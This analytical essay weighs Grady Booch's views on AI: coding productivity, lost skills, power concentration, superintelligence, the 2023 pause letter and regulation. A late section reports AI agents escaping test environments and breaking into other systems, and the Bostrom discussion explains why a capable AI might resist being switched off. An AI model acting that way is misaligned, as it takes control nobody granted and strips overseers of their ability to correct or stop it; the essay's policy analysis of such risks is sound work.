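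*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up coding in a real company. It is weaker evidence that AI increases useful work, since developers who know that management is counting can split one change into two. The reversal rate also reflects only the faults that somebody has noticed.

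Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

Part of this result supports Booch's argument. If writing code were most of software engineering, releases would have risen almost as fast as coding, so something else must be holding them back, perhaps review or the decisions he says are the real job. The downloads fit his argument less well, because he expects cheaper software to find new users. Download figures do leave out the kind of program he praises most, such as a script an accountant writes for private use. Many such scripts could save a great deal of time, but they don't employ programmers.

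### Losing the skill to check

Booch says that fundamentals matter more as the tools improve, and on Oxide and Friends he saw a danger in people surrendering to these abstractions. His own use of an AI tool shows how easily this happens. He wanted to draw a network of historical figures with D3, a JavaScript library for charts that he had never used, so he asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, for a tiny example with five nodes. He studied the code and then asked for changes. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's view that people understand only what they do themselves, but said he was curious about too many things to learn them all.

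This is reasonable for someone with five decades of experience, but a beginner may not have the knowledge to rely on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar situation at Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then gave everyone a quiz. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The study covered only one short session, so it did not measure effects over a career. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who simply took its code, and Booch's way of studying the five-node example is close to the first approach.

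The loss matters because today's beginners are supposed to become the people who check the models. Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, uses the term "supervision paradox" for the way reliance on AI tools disrupts the learning people need to supervise those tools. Thoughtworks (2026), which organised the retreat that Verraes attended, reported that participants in several sessions independently raised the same fear. They described an apprenticeship crisis in which senior engineers work only with agents and juniors lose the practice that builds their judgement.

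Willison (2026) quoted different conclusions from an earlier retreat, where participants said junior developers had never been more profitable, because AI shortens the period in which they cost more than they contribute. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers hired during the long boom who had never learned the fundamentals. Both sets of conclusions come from invited practitioners comparing impressions. Both could be right, since a junior who is profitable this year may be learning too little to become a good senior engineer later.

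### Billionaires and the balance of power

A weaker job market would also give programmers less power to refuse their employers, because they would be easier to replace. If agents can build a surveillance system, its owner needs fewer people to cooperate, which leaves fewer who might object or tell a journalist.

Booch did not make that argument, but it helps to explain his best-known remark about power. On Oxide and Friends he said that he was not worried about the rise of superintelligence but about "billionaires who wish to use these things to increase their power". He did not defend this view at length. His remarks there and elsewhere suggest that it rests on three premises: software changes the balance of power, an effect he compared to that of nuclear weapons; a few people own the most capable AI systems; and those owners can use the systems without answering to the people affected.

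The first premise is sound, and it does not depend on AI being especially intelligent. Booch told The Pragmatic Engineer that software can now track where a person is at all times. A government or company that once needed hundreds of people to follow its critics can do it with a database. So he can consistently think that language models are overrated and that they are dangerous in the wrong hands. But a more capable system would give its owner more power, so he has more reason to worry about billionaires if AI has the abilities he tends to doubt. The premises also give no reason to dismiss the danger from the systems themselves.

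Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public offers a detailed test of the other two premises. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), public shareholders will have almost no control. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders' control ends only after the number of them in that company has stayed below three for 90 days.

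This supports Booch on concentration, since a handful of people can outvote every other investor in one of the leading AI companies. His word "billionaires" fits less well, because the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and the structure lets them do so without losing their votes. Control at Anthropic therefore does not depend on keeping the money. The trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, which gives them less reason to put profit first. They are a real check on the founders, though the public does not choose them and the trust's powers can be amended. Courts can also hold AI companies to account, as Anthropic's settlement with authors showed. "Without being answerable" is therefore too strong, but most people affected by these companies' decisions have no say in them.

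The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weakens the second premise. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices or changes the rules. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies of all sizes adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, the tool Booch used for his chart. The Republican committee chairs behind the report regard the trend as a security risk.

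Open models spread power among companies more than among ordinary people. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, large companies make most of them, and running them for millions of users takes expensive hardware. They make it harder for one owner to control everybody's access to AI, but a billionaire can download them too, so they do nothing to stop a powerful user from misusing AI.

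### Secrecy, hype and IBM

When Booch signed the pause letter in April 2023, he also complained that companies offered language models to the public without disclosing their training data, design or safeguards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on such disclosures. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had added new criteria and companies. Companies were especially secretive about training data, the computing power they used, and how their models affect people after release.

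Booch's charge was therefore too sweeping about the whole industry, but largely right about data. IBM, his employer at the time, scored highest at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result gives his complaint some support, because it shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM's models do not compete with the strongest ones, so it may have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

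Booch objects more to the people who sell AI than to the technology. In a 2025 post he said that he was not anti-AI, but opposed those who hype it for wealth and power. That November he wrote on Bluesky that any sufficiently advanced AI hype is "indistinguishable from grift". His behaviour is consistent with this, since he told Orosz that Claude was his "go to system" while rejecting its maker's forecast. But "grift" implies an intent to deceive, and Booch has not shown that Amodei disbelieves his own forecast, since an executive can profit from a prediction he sincerely holds.

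Booch made most of these criticisms while he worked for IBM, which sells AI to businesses. The remark about billionaires came after he left, but the pause letter, the complaint about secrecy and the line about grift came before. IBM could gain if customers came to distrust its more secretive competitors, which is the same kind of interest Booch holds against Amodei. That is no reason to reject his complaint about secrecy, which the index largely supports.

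Booch has been less forthcoming about IBM's conduct. On Oxide and Friends he criticised Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI by name, and recalled telling Bill Gates that Microsoft was too dysfunctional for him to work there, but he made no comparable criticism of IBM. Its Watson system would have been a fair subject, since IBM promoted it as a tool to help choose cancer treatments and sold much of its health data business in 2022 after disappointing results.

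## Whether to regulate present uses or possible future dangers

Booch's best-known statement about superintelligence is *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a talk that TED published in 2017. He was responding to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival. On Oxide and Friends, Booch recalled that the book had annoyed him. In the talk, he said that worrying about superintelligence now was "in many ways a dangerous distraction" from the human and social issues that computing already raises.

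That conclusion needs three premises. The first is that people have limited attention for AI, so worrying about one danger leaves less for others. The second is that superintelligence is too remote to deserve much of that attention, and the third is that computing already presents problems. Booch argued mainly for the second and took the first for granted. For the third he listed four questions: how to organise society when it needs less labour, how to spread education while respecting differences, how to extend life through better health care, and how to reach the stars. The last three are mostly opportunities. His list omits misinformation, bias and secrecy, his main complaints in recent years, so he could make a stronger case today.

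### His answers to Bostrom

Booch argued that engineers pass on their values to an AI when they teach it through examples. Someone who trains an AI legal assistant on the law also gives it the law's sense of mercy and justice. He said he would trust such a system at least as much as a well-trained person. He also distinguished knowing a great deal from being able to act on it. HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a threat only because it ran the whole ship, and nobody is building an AI that controls the weather or the tides. He added that superintelligent systems would have to compete with human economies for resources and that, in any case, "we can always unplug them".

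Two of these answers are weakened by a project he described in the same talk, an AI for a NASA mission to Mars. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to get there, too long for Houston to deal with an emergency, so the sensible solution was to put mission control inside the spacecraft. An AI doing this job would run much of the ship, and the crew could hardly unplug it halfway to Mars. People would have given it that control for good practical reasons, so it would not need to seize it.

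Booch described Bostrom's fear as one of machines with an "insatiable thirst for information". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains the more ordinary reasoning behind it. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a capable AI would have a reason to resist being switched off. If it also planned and persuaded much better than people do, it might see the attempt coming. Swoboda and colleagues therefore doubt that people could rely on stepping in once a superintelligence exists. If they are right, the time to worry about superintelligence is while it is still remote, which is the opposite of Booch's advice.

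### How remote?

In his early 2023 conversation with Marcus, Booch said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible as a human mind, was "a few generations" away. He thought researchers were making progress on the separate parts of a mind but did not know how to combine them. Marcus expected AGI within about 75 years. Booch's calm depends heavily on his timetable, since he also said he would be frightened if AGI arrived within a single generation. He thought governments could not handle it wisely and a giant corporation would probably own it.

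By February 2026 Booch had a more technical reason not to worry about language models. He said on Oxide and Friends that they cannot invent theories because their design only lets them extrapolate from their training data.

Later that year, AI produced new mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere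 continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

Finding a proof means inventing intermediate ideas and guessing which of them will help, which looks a good deal like forming theories. Booch could reply that a proof is deduction, which he accepts that models can do, but only checking a proof is purely deductive. He could add that Alpöge guided Claude's approach, although Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Success in mathematics does not show that a model could explain a strange new disease, but it does make the limits of language models a poor reason for confidence that superintelligence is far away. In 2023 Booch himself expected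 AI of some kind to be able to form theories, to a degree, within a few decades.

### The pause letter

Given his TED talk, Booch was an unlikely signatory of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. The institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, wanted laboratories to agree on safety measures during a six-month halt, and wanted governments to impose the halt if the laboratories refused. It described a race to build "digital minds" that even their creators could not control, and asked whether society should risk losing control of civilisation.

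Booch signed because of present harms, corporate secrecy and a sense of professional duty. "My experience and my professional ethics tell me I must take a stand," he said, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Everywhere, All at Once* (2023). In his 2002 essay, he held that developers are responsible for what they release, and here he applied that view to other people's products.

He also appealed to Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru rejected the letter. The institute had cited that paper, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, as evidence of the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". She replied that one of the biggest harms is claiming that language models have such intelligence, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Bender called the letter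 "just dripping with AI hype". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that it presented a futuristic version of each risk and left out the version already hurting people.

Booch usually makes similar objections, yet he signed a letter that described the technology in a way he would normally attack. He could want companies to slow down without contradicting himself, whether their models were brilliant or merely unreliable. But a pause in training would have done little to address his own complaints, because GPT-4 and its rivals would have stayed on sale.

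Many others signed with similar reservations. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to alert regulators.

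Several of them objected to what they saw as bad engineering. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it. Booch might have said the same. He is not among the paper's named contributors, but some were anonymous, so it is unclear whether he took part. The sample is also small, and people who answer such an email may have more to explain than those who ignore it. Still, the survey shows that signing the letter is weak evidence of a belief in extinction.

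BCS, in *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'* (2023), shared many of these concerns but opposed the pause. It thought some governments and companies would ignore a pause, which could give people with bad intentions an advantage. It preferred independent audits, clear warnings to users and professional registration for the people who build AI. Registration, which Booch has not proposed, would give his ideas about responsible developers institutional support.

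### Rules on uses and rules on models

The letter's threshold depended on how powerful a model was, regardless of how people used it. Lawyers call this model-based regulation. Use-based regulation applies to particular tasks, such as choosing employees or diagnosing patients.

Much of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that it builds on European product safety law and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. A program that uses a language model to rank job applicants is in the high-risk tier, so its maker must manage the risks, check the data and allow for human oversight. Nearly all of those duties disappear if the same model is used in a spam filter.

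California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models, whatever their customers do with them. These companies must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as an attempt to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities" of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he argued smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

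Most governments combine the two approaches. The first draft of the EU's act did not specifically cover systems like ChatGPT, but legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). In the United States, a federal framework described by the National Law Review would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection. If Congress adopted it, state laws that regulate models, such as SB 53, would be the most likely to be overridden.

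Booch stresses present harm, but a law that regulated only the uses of AI would miss much of what he objects to. Such a law could address a biased recommendation to an employer, but companies take people's data without consent while they are building a model, before anyone has used it. The training data and design that he wants companies to disclose are also facts about the model rather than its uses.

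He has not said which kind of law he prefers or set out a regulatory programme. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU's act or California's bills. Nor has he said in his main talks and interviews on AI whether companies should need a licence to train powerful models, or pay for the damage those models do. He came closest at the end of his conversation with Marcus, when he said that these things "cannot be left up to us technologists" and that people like him should be only one voice, but he did not say what should be decided.

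### IBM's position

IBM did have a clear position, but it should not be attributed to Booch. About eight weeks after the letter appeared, Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, products whose rules depend on what they are for. She also opposed a new AI agency, writing in The Hill that it would know far less about railways than the existing railway regulator does. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made a similar argument in May 2026, saying that the rules for banking, health care and telecoms already cover AI in those industries, according to PYMNTS.

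By then Booch had left IBM. In 2023, while he still worked there, he had signed a letter calling for limits on the technology itself. His 2008 column resembles Montgomery's argument because he placed the moral issue in how people use a technology. But that view doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, since a person can think dynamite is morally neutral and still want its factories licensed.

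### When a rule on uses comes too late

Unlike a wrench, an AI agent can take many steps after its last instruction. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other systems. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. An agent in a test isn't yet screening job applicants or reading X-rays, so a rule about those uses doesn't cover it. Rules on models can also fail to cover such tests. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts them outside the EU's act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

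In these incidents, AI acted outside the limits its makers set, on a small scale, which critics had long described as a speculative risk. The incidents did not involve superintelligence and do not show that it is close. Booch's TED talk offers little help with this risk. He said that HAL was dangerous only because it controlled everything on the ship, but an agent that can break into other systems may gain control that nobody gave it. However, the companies did find out what their agents had done, which suggests that human oversight still works at this level of ability.

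Deliberate misuse raises a similar problem. Booch told the TED audience that he did not fear AI in the hands of a "lone wolf", because training such a system takes far more than one person's resources. That was reasonable in 2017, but a lone attacker can now download a model that a large company has already trained. A rule against using AI to make a chemical weapon will not deter someone planning to make one, since making one is already a crime. Earlier safeguards, such as testing models before release, have a better chance of stopping them.

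Model-based rules address this only if they cover the right models. Swoboda and colleagues mention an AI for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A threshold based on size or cost could miss a specialised system like that. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Researchers have tested the premise that Booch took for granted. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

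People who read the catastrophic headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not become consistently less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group considered these harms more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave some support to Booch's view, as readers of catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

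*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that five headlines cannot show how a parliament spends its time or a foundation its money, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that lawmakers can attend to both present harms and future dangers. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. One author of the Swoboda paper works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives him an interest in the answer, though anyone can check the examples. The paper also concedes some real trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Booch's premise is probably true of a research team with a fixed budget, but much less true of the public.

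### Who gains from the fear

Booch's side has a better argument about motives. An executive who warns that AI might end the world also advertises how powerful the company's product is, makes the company look responsible, and draws attention away from what the product is doing to people now. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* also argued that such talk fuels a race between nations and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. Booch said on Oxide and Friends that AI "doomerism" gets a lot of press, while being level-headed will not get anyone on Fox News.

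Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in investment more simply than fear does. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Whistleblowers also alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety, which would be odd if the company profited from alarm. Companies may also have a reason to avoid frightening lawmakers, who might respond with strict laws. That last point is less persuasive than it looks, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google had both asked governments for regulation by 2023, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small competitor.

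Companies can sometimes gain from fear of future AI. This is a good reason to keep their executives from writing the rules alone, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, and many signers of the pause letter were academics with no AI model to sell. Companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI. Booch gave his TED talk at an event held with IBM, when he was a chief scientist on its Watson work and the company was trying to persuade hospitals and businesses to trust AI.
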